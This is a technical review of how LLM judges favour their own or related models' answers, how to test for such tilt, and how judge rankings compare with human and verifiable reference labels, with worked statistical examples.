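Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. Seven of the 20 failed the researchers' competence test, which required them to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time on pairs with a large difference in quality. Among the remaining 13, six favoured their own answers, five favoured other models' answers, and two showed no significant preference.

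The baseline corrects for a judge's indecision but not for its general preferences, such as for a certain style, which Yang and colleagues intended it to remove. Either answer in an outside pair could be the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge sticks to one answer.

A judge can seem to favour its own answers, or other models' answers, even if its choices don't depend on who wrote them. Suppose it always prefers an answer with a bulleted list, and picks whichever answer comes first if both or neither have one. Half of the other models' answers have lists. If the judge's own answers always have one, it chooses them in both orders 50% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and so seems to favour itself by 25 points. If its own answers never have lists, it seems to favour others by 25 points.

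Shared tastes like this cancel out when we average across the judges, because any advantage they give one model is a disadvantage for another. The average difference for the 20 judges is only +1.7 points. This suggests that many of the large positive and negative results reflect which styles judges like in general, and that these judges had little preference for answers just because they were their own.

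### Eight judges that all favoured themselves

The clinical study by Ansari and colleagues compares how different judges treat the same answer. Practising US physicians had submitted its 620 questions to a medical search service, and the eight judges, all recent models, ranked the answers without seeing who wrote them. The self-preference measure for an answer is

average place from the seven other judges − place from its own judge

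All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Answer quality doesn't explain this difference, because every judge sees the same text. Places, unlike scores, also don't depend on how leniently a judge marks. The places in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Judge | Own answer's place, by its own judge | Own answer's place, by other judges | Difference | Score given to own answer, compared with other judges (0 to 5) |
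|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Scores alone can mislead. Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them much higher. It must therefore have scored its rivals' answers even more harshly, or ranked those answers lower than its own scores implied.

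Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so a judge's ranking of its own answer could be correct even if the other judges' rankings differ. But the places that the eight judges gave their own answers can't all be correct, because they average 3.4, and the places in any ranking of eight answers average 4.5. Whatever the true ranking is, the judges placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average.

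This argument doesn't prove that any particular judge is biased. Opus placed its own answers almost as high as possible, but a perfect judge would do the same if those answers really were the best. The other judges already placed Opus's answers at 2.0, so its difference couldn't have been much larger than 1. Judges whose answers were placed lower by the others had room for a larger difference, so ranking the judges by this measure is unfair to them.

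The result held up when Ansari and colleagues changed the set-up. Without a list of criteria, the average difference was 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. On 200 simulated consultations, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

### Studies that found no self-preference

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written description of a product, research paper or film and a description of the same item written by one of the five. It compared how often the models chose their own descriptions with how often they chose each other's, after adjusting for how appealing each model's descriptions were and how much each judge favoured model-written text in general.

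The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test this against chance, Żatuchin calculated the same figure for all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five writers, and 17 gave a figure at least as high as the true matching. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin declares a business interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

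This calculation gives a very different result for the MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues, in which five newer models graded each other. The models scored their own answers 0.68 points out of 10 higher than the other scores would predict, and none of the other 119 ways of matching judges to models gives a higher figure. Some of this comes from the Qwen judge's narrow range of scores. Without Qwen, the figure falls to 0.43, but the true matching still gives the highest one.

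In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements, then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because every model chose from the same sentences, the judges had no writing style to favour. After adjusting for the judges' severity and the quality of the selections, the models scored their own selections 0.18 points higher than the others. The difference fell to 0.003 when two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks were excluded. These figures are averages, and a separate analysis of all ten judges found that the difference varied widely from judge to judge.

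In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-range models review corrections to drafts that had broken a rule, such as writing in capitals. A program had confirmed that each correction worked. The models rejected 15.3% of corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4% of corrections to the same drafts. With only 85 drafts, the study can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points.

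### Why the results differ

We can compare four of these studies on roughly the same scale by asking how much more often a judge chooses an answer because it wrote it.

| Study | Judges | What the judge compares | Average advantage for own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Mostly open models, up to 72B | A wrong answer with a right one | 4.8 points |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 models, mostly from 2025 | Two equally good answers | 1.7 points |
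| Żatuchin | 5 older models | A model's text with a person's | 1.9 points |
| Ansari and colleagues, questions | 8 recent models | Eight models' answers | 15 points |
| Ansari and colleagues, consultations | The same 8 models | Eight models' conversations | About 7 points |

Part of the contradiction between Yang and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues comes from their definitions. If a judge writes in a style that all judges like, the equal-quality test counts its preference for that style as self-preference. In the clinical study, this shared preference cancels out because the other judges reward the style too. One study can therefore find both positive and negative scores while the other finds scores of only one sign, even if the judges behave similarly. But the definitions don't explain why the averages are also far apart, at 1.7 and 15 points.

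Some of this difference may be due to how close the candidates were. In the clinical study, judges scored their own answers an average of 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale than the other scores would predict. But only 0.25 points separated the models in second and sixth place, and the judges had to rank them without ties, so a small preference could move an answer several places. In Żatuchin's data, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, which left less room for any extra preference for a judge's own answers.

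The kind of task probably matters too. A model that rates one treatment as best will recommend it in its own answer and reward answers that recommend it when judging. Two descriptions of the same product contain much the same facts, so this effect is smaller. The same eight models showed only about half as much self-preference on consultations as on questions, which confirms that the task makes a difference but doesn't explain why.

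It is unclear why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference for other models' answers in one study while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own in the other. The change of version, the task or the test could explain this. It is also unclear why the two GPT judges in the clinical study had by far the largest differences. Yang and colleagues' results don't address this because they used a GPT model to set the quality scores and tested none as a judge. Running the equal-quality test on the stored clinical answers would separate the effect of the test from the effect of the models.

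### Possible causes

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. This is a correlation, and a distinctive writing style could produce both the recognition and the preference. Żatuchin also cites two later studies that found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own text.

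**Preferring predictable text.** Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a piece of text, with lower values for more predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that judges rate text with low perplexity more highly than people do, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge would favour its own answers even without recognising them. It might also favour answers from related models. An experiment in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) suggests that style contributes to self-preference. According to Żatuchin's summary, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

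A judge may favour its own answers because they match its beliefs, which would fit the strong effect on clinical questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Roytburg and colleagues still found some self-preference when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

**Reacting to labels.** In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, and the true author made no difference. With research proposals, labelling the work as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores.

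Ansari and colleagues, however, found that showing the models' names reduced self-preference slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The two results may be compatible, because a judge may be unable to identify which model it is. In that case, the label "GPT-5.6 Sol" wouldn't mark an answer as the judge's own, whereas "your own selection" would. Hiding names is sensible, but it didn't remove self-preference in the clinical study.

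### How to test a judge

1. Remove model names from the answers, along with any wording that tells the judge which are its own.
2. Have the judge and at least three judges from other developers grade the same stored answers, including some from the judge's own model.
3. For each rival, calculate how far the judge's own model leads under the judge. Then calculate its average lead under the neutral judges, meaning those unrelated to either model. The first lead minus the second is the judge's tilt.
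4. Grade the answers again to see how much the tilt varies by chance.
5. If there are reference labels, find the prompts where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is right. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer and see whether the judge's preference shrinks. This matters because a tilt alone could mean that the judge is right and the neutral judges are wrong.
6. Compare the tilt with the lead under the neutral judges.

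On MT-Bench, the GPT judge puts GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Flash by 0.47 points. The three neutral judges (Qwen, Llama and Claude) put GPT-5.2 behind by 0.16 on average, so the GPT judge tilts towards its own model by 0.63 points. That is about four times the gap the neutral judges found, so the GPT judge's scores can't be used to decide which model is better. The Gemini judge puts Gemini ahead by 0.17 points, which is almost no tilt relative to the neutral judges.

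Self-preference doesn't always change the ranking. The GPT judge also gives GPT a bigger lead over Llama than the neutral judges do, but GPT ranks above Llama either way. Self-preference doesn't affect how the GPT judge orders Gemini, Claude and Llama. If a judge's self-preference is large, one solution is to keep that judge for ranking the other candidates and use the neutral judges to place its own model.

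Adding models helps more than adding prompts when testing whether judges in general favour their own answers. Żatuchin calculated the chance of detecting a five-point preference when every model judges every other model's text. With five models and 200 choices per pairing, the chance is 66%. Increasing the number of choices to 3,000 raises it to 85%, while using eight models with 200 choices raises it to 86%.

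## Testing whether a judge favours related models

Some leaderboards don't let a model grade its own answers but may still let a related model grade them. The clinical study by Ansari and colleagues, which used two models from each of four families, shows why this matters. On average, a judge ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher than the seven other judges did. The two judges in a family together ranked the family's answers 1.27 places higher than the six judges from other families did.

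Ansari and colleagues note that the second figure mixes family preference with self-preference, because it includes each answer's own judge. Combining the two figures separates them. Compared with judges from other families, suppose an answer's own judge places it a places higher and the other judge in its family places it s places higher. The seven other judges include that relative, which raises their average by s/7, so

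a − s/7 = 1.22 and (a + s)/2 = 1.27

The solution is a ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2. Replacing each judge with its relative would have removed only about a sixth of the advantage.

Related models can also benefit when the criteria are objective. On LiveCodeBench, the family ratios from Pombal and colleagues imply that GPT-5 wrongly passed about 22% of the tests that GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests it had failed itself and 1.9% of those failed by unrelated models, though harder-to-spot bugs may again explain part of the difference.

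### Four families that judge one another

Awuni and colleagues studied four open-model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge graded its own answers, because the study was designed to measure family preference alone. The 194 prompts came from the chatbot benchmarks MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. For each prompt, the four judges compared all six pairs of candidate families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total (194 × 6 × 2 × 4).

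A candidate's support from a judge is its win rate under that judge, with ties counted as half a win. The Qwen judge, for example, gave Qwen's answers a support of 0.620.

The obvious test is to compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen models, 0.620, with its support for the other families. Each comparison produces one win in total and each family takes part in half of the comparisons, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2. The other three therefore average (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460, and Qwen appears to gain 0.160.

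But a fair judge would also give Qwen more support if its answers were better. To see how quality enters the figure, split the support that judge j gives candidate i in the same way as the MT-Bench scores:

P(i, j) = 0.5 + c(i) + x(i, j)

There is no judge offset, because every judge hands out the same total. The candidate effects c add up to zero over the candidates. The interactions x add up to zero over the candidates for each judge, and over the judges for each candidate. For a family f:

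1. Its own judge gives it 0.5 + c(f) + x(f, f).
2. The same judge gives the other three families an average of 0.5 − [c(f) + x(f, f)]/3.
3. The difference is 4/3 × [c(f) + x(f, f)], which includes the family's quality, c(f).

Comparing different judges' scores for the same candidate solves this problem. The other three judges give family f an average score of 0.5 + c(f) − x(f, f)/3. Subtracting this from the score in step 1 leaves 4/3 × x(f, f), with no quality term. The other judges gave Qwen an average of 0.544, so its lift is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. The remaining 0.084 of the original 0.160 came from Qwen's quality.

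| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Gain by the first method | Lift by the second method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | about 0.06 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | about 0.06 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |

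The average lift is 6.7 percentage points. Qwen and Yi have the same lift by the second method. The first method makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look unbiased, mostly because Qwen was the strongest candidate and Yi the weakest.

The second method also has a weakness, because a judge that favours its own family must give less support to the others. If the Gemma, Yi and Llama judges each favour their own family, Qwen gets less support from them, and even a neutral Qwen judge will seem to favour Qwen. If each judge takes the extra support equally from its three rivals, the published lifts correspond to an own-family preference of about 0.07 for the Gemma judge, 0.06 for Qwen and Yi, and only 0.01 for Llama, which is too small to tell from zero. Comparing two families using only judges unrelated to either avoids this problem.

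Answer order, by contrast, could make the measured family preference too low. These judges often reversed their verdict when the order changed, and each reversal counts as a tie, which hides any preference on that pair. The average lift was 0.211 on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, but this isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs come disproportionately from judges that reversed less often, such as Qwen.

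### What the quality checks can and can't rule out

Awuni and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts which answer a judge supports. Sharing a family with the judge raised a candidate's odds of being supported by 31% (a coefficient of 0.270). The coefficient rose slightly, to 0.301, when they added the candidates' Bradley-Terry strength, similarity of style, length, the families involved and the type of task to the regression.

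As a check that didn't rely on model judges, three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Awuni and colleagues excluded one researcher under rules set in advance, partly for agreeing poorly with the others. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. On the 248 pairs that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, adding the human verdict raised the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382.

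These checks are weaker evidence than they seem. Every answer went to all four judges, exactly one of which was related to it, so the related judges didn't get better answers than the unrelated ones. Adding a measure of answer quality therefore couldn't have lowered the coefficient much, whatever caused the preference. The checks leave open whether the related judge is right, perhaps because it detects merits that the others miss. Researchers could help answer this by using the human verdicts on the pairs where related and unrelated judges disagree, but 248 pairs may be too few.

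The average lift was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis that Awuni and colleagues tried, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231, so the direction of the result is fairly secure. Its size is less certain. Leaving out the Qwen judge lowered the average lift to 0.037. A rerun without the compression used in the main study gave 0.066, almost the same as the original, but it used the smaller judges from each family, which had given 0.046 with compression.

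### How much the choice of panel changes

The study also compared other panels with a balanced panel of all four judges. When one judge was related to one of the two candidates, the outcome differed from the balanced panel's in 18.5% of comparisons. The Qwen judge alone differed in 22.1%, and the Gemma judge alone in 58.3%.

Family preference is only one reason for these changes. The Gemma judge mostly chose whichever answer came first, which explains much of its 58.3%. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes, depending on the family. These percentages are for outcomes on single prompts, and many of the changes could cancel out in a ranking.

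Awuni and colleagues point out that the 6.7-point average lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in AlpacaEval's top ten. This gives a sense of scale but doesn't show that AlpacaEval's order is wrong. The lift comes from comparing four open judges over three opponents each, while AlpacaEval uses one GPT-4 Turbo judge, one baseline and a correction for length. Also, family preference changes the order of two neighbours only if it helps one more than the other. If neither is related to the judge, the gap between them should hardly change.

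### Results with other judges

Awuni and colleagues used models from 2024 and open-ended prompts in English. Studies with other judges have had mixed results.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers in seven languages. They calculated how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The human verdicts largely cancel out, so the result again compares judges with each other.

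Across ten pairs of judge and related model, judges favoured their relatives by an average of 4.4 points, excluding the two cases where a model judged its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured two older Claude models by 6.3 and 7.6 points. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4 by 11.0, but GPT-4o mini marked GPT-4 down by 7.0. An earlier study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found differences between families, as GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives but Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

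The effect can also be small or absent. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but the Qwen judge marked down a model from its own family by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families and found no effect larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

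*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, used GPT-5.4 as its judge. GPT-5.5 scored 52.6% under this judge, 51.2% under Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% under the open model GLM-5. It ranked last of three models under every judge.

The type of verdict may explain some of the disagreement. In AgentAbstain, each of the other two judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on at least 91.9% of verdicts, which left little room for favouritism. In PRIMEAPE, favouritism (including self-preference) averaged 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, but only 1.7 for safety.

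### Whether judges favour text they can predict

Predictable text may cause family preference as well as self-preference. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The typical probability per token was about 50% for answers from related models and 25% for others. Adding this measure to the regression lowered the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Unlike answer quality, predictability differs from judge to judge, so it could have explained the whole effect, but the remaining preference was still statistically significant.

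The 61% does not measure how much of the family preference is caused by predictability. Two models trained on similar data may write and favour the same kind of answer, so a judge could find a related model's text predictable without favouring it for that reason. Coefficients in this type of regression can also change when a variable is added, even if that variable explains none of the effect. A direct test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

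Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found reason to doubt that judges learn this preference in training. They tested two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made OLMo-2's stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured by a model from the other family.

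But when asked which story was better, no trained judge increased its preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. It also tested only for a general preference for predictable text, because no judge saw stories from its own model family.

Pombal and colleagues examined the role of predictability in self-preference. Among the most predictable quarter of LiveCodeBench answers, judges still wrongly passed their own failed answers 1.48 times as often as those of other models. Predictability is a useful warning sign of self-preference, but this result suggests it probably isn't the whole cause.

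### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models can also resemble each other without belonging to the same family. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this resemblance with a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. The statistic shows how much more often two models choose the same answer to multiple-choice questions than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy.

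Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of questions (0.8 × 0.8) and pick the same wrong option on 1% (0.2 × 0.2/4), so their chance agreement is 65%. If they agree on 79% of questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.4. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

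Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

Much of this is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble a good judge and should score well. With accuracy held constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but all remained significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%.

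A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it accepts wrong answers that match them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, and underrated more accurate ones. An answer key should remove most of this advantage. Goel and colleagues caution that their results don't prove similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

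Choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough to avoid favouritism. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 open models, the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of other developers' models. Those models are now outdated, so the analysis needs repeating with current ones.

### What should count as related

Most studies count models as related if they share a developer or product name. *Re-Search* (2026), for example, leaves out the GPT-oss-120B judge when it recalculates GPT-5.4's score, because both models come from OpenAI. Names are easy to check but unreliable. Zephyr is built on Mistral 7B, but its name doesn't show this. Developers also train models on other models' answers (distillation) and may not disclose it. Pombal and colleagues suggest that most models are probably related to some degree, and they call the best way to define relatedness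 an open question.

Models from the same family may also judge differently. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed hardly more than judges from different families, with an average kappa of 0.30 compared with 0.29. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B were the exception, with a kappa of 0.64.

| Kind of relation | How to check it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer line | Compare names and developers | Relatives sold under other names |
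| Shared training | Read the documentation for base models and sources of training data | Distillation that the developer hasn't disclosed |
| Similar mistakes | Compare answers to questions with a key | Shared preferences for style |
| Predictable text | Calculate the probability the judge gives each answer | Shared beliefs expressed in different words |

The first two are enough for choosing judges before a test, and nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Distillation needs particular care when comparing alignment methods, because of preference leakage. The other two can show which of the remaining judge-candidate pairs to examine more closely. The tilt test for self-preference also works for each of those pairs, with the suspected relative in place of the judge's own model.

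## Checking judges against people and verifiable answers

A judge swap can't show which judge is right. That takes reference labels, which are verdicts from people or from an automatic checker.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on rankings

Answer-level agreement is how often a judge's verdicts on single answers or pairs of answers match the reference labels. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of the candidates matches the ranking the labels produce. A judge can have high answer-level agreement but low system-level agreement, or the reverse.

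Suppose candidates A and B answer 100 prompts. People prefer A's answer on 60 of them and B's on 40.

| | Verdicts that match people's | Errors where people preferred A | Errors where people preferred B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 88 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 40 | B wins, 52 to 48 |
| Judge 2 | 70 | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | A wins, 54 to 46 |

Judge 1 makes fewer than half as many errors as Judge 2 but picks the wrong winner, because all its errors favour B. Judge 2 is wrong 30% of the time whichever answer people preferred, so many of its errors cancel out. If a judge reverses people's verdicts at the same rate, e, for both candidates, a true win rate of w becomes

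½ + (1 − 2e)(w − ½)

The result is closer to 50% than w is, but it stays on the same side of 50% as long as e is below one half. A ranking can therefore stay the same despite many evenly spread errors, but a few errors that all help one candidate can change it.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, looked for this pattern in 48 judges. Forty were language models (ten models, each with four grading formats) and eight were reward models, which are trained to score answers. The judges graded 63 candidates on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and the researchers compared each judge's ranking with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. Judges that scored higher on RewardBench, an answer-level test, weren't always better at ranking, although the grading prompts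 in the two tests also differed.

For each candidate, Gera and colleagues calculated how far its win rates under these now outdated judges differed from its win rates with people, after correcting for judges that exaggerate every gap. Judges whose bias varied more between candidates tended to rank less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Most also underrated GPT-4-0613, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Because most judges made each error, swapping one judge for another might not have revealed it.

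In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ordered 12 judges by their accuracy on single comparisons and then by the accuracy of their rankings. The two orders differed substantially. Both measures of agreement used the same prompts and answers, so a difference in data couldn't explain the result.

Gao and colleagues also tested how judges handle closely matched candidates. With GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval, Kendall's tau fell by 0.25 when they counted only pairs within about 40 points of each other on Chatbot Arena's rating scale. At a 40-point gap, people prefer the better model about 56% of the time. The researchers had already excluded pairs too close for the human votes to separate, so noise in the human ranking is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

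### How well current judges match people

Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with human votes on 20 strong models, using English prompts from Chatbot Arena. For their prompted judges, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. The Spearman correlation between rankings ranged from 0.67 for Qwen3.5-27B (95% interval 0.28 to 0.87) to 0.78 for DeepSeek V3.2 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.92). The intervals overlap too much for these correlations to show which judge ranks best.

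*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* used 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine candidate models. Five judges compared the same pairs of answers as the voters, with each pair presented in both orders. The last column of the table is derived from Kendall's tau.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Pairs of candidates in a different order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
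| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Before collecting the verdicts, the researchers predicted that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. Kappa was as low as they expected, but the median tau was only 0.67. Kappa was low partly because the study left out votes for a tie but let the judges call one, so every tie they called counted as a disagreement.

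In this study, unlike in the two earlier ones, judges that agreed more with people on single answers also ranked the candidates better. But the kappa values are hard to interpret. Haiku's kappa of 0.27 looks poor, yet its ranking differed from the voters' on only two pairs of candidates.

Grading more answers helps only if the judge tends to prefer the same candidates as people do. The researchers took 23 pairs of candidates on which human voters had a clear preference, and drew repeated samples of verdicts to find how many were needed to match the voters' choice at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Human votes, which are noisier, needed 50 or more on eight pairs. Luna fell short of 95% on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

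### Raw agreement, kappa and the choice of test

*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on three sets of reference labels, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied human preferences, JudgeBench supplied 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench supplied pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The study concludes that raw agreement overstates a judge's skill by about 34 to 41 points. Chance probably accounts for only part of that gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time. That would give a kappa of about 0.70 if chance alone produced 50% agreement, but its reported kappa is 0.51. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Two papers could therefore report 85% agreement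 and a kappa of 0.5 for the same judge.

The choice of test changed the order of the judges. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the largest shift as 14). More than half of the judges moved by at least four places. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that some of these moves mean little, but Llama's isn't one of them:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
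|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The two judges are almost equally good at predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, but Opus is much better at telling a right answer from a wrong one. MT-Bench would therefore be the wrong basis for choosing a judge for a mathematics or code benchmark.

Verifiable answers distinguish between judges more clearly than human preferences do, and they don't depend on taste. But they cover only what a program or an answer key can check. A judge that never accepts a wrong sum may still favor one candidate's tone in a condolence letter. Reference labels are most relevant when they cover the benchmark's own prompts and candidates, because a judge's errors depend on both.

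### Whether a newer or larger judge settles the matter

When two judges disagree, the newer or larger one isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues, who coined the term "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They made 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two datasets, LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 points.

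Datasets of this size can miss small gains, which can add up. On LLMBar, the largest Qwen3 model scored 67.8%. On PandaLM, a set of broader comparisons, it scored 76.9%, no better than the smallest model's 77.9%. No judge was best on all four datasets.

In *Reliability without Validity*, newer judges did better mainly at recognising correct answers. The five judges with the highest kappas on JudgeBench all came out in 2026. On MT-Bench, however, GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had the lowest kappa, below several models from 2024.

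Larger judges weren't better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes either. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Haiku 4.5 matched the voters better than the larger and newer Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The larger models may have noticed errors that the voters missed, but the votes alone can't be used to check this. Haiku is therefore the better judge for predicting what Chatbot Arena's users will prefer, but not necessarily for finding the most accurate model.

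### Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

People can't grade everything, but they can grade enough answers to estimate the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use those rates to correct the judge's score. Their method, which adapts a 1978 formula for imperfect tests, needs three figures for answers marked correct or incorrect:

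- p, the share of all answers that the judge marks correct
- q₁, the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks correct
- q₀, the share of truly incorrect answers that the judge marks incorrect

If the true share of correct answers is θ, the judge marks correct a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers from each of two candidates. People then label 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from each candidate to measure q₁ and q₀.

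| | Marked correct by the judge (p) | q₁ | q₀ | Corrected score (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 73.0% | 95% | 60% | (0.73 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 60% |
| Candidate B | 65.5% | 90% | 80% | (0.655 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 65% |

The judge puts A ahead by 7.5 points because it accepts 40% of A's wrong answers but only 20% of B's. The correction puts B ahead by 5 points. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both candidates, the correction would have changed the size of the gap but not the order. To correct a ranking, people therefore need to label answers from every candidate, and error rates measured on old candidates may not apply to a new one.

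Even so, 400 labels aren't enough to show that B is better. By the variance formula from Lee and colleagues, B's 5-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. If people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from each candidate, and the judge's scores had been ignored, the margin would have been about 9 points.

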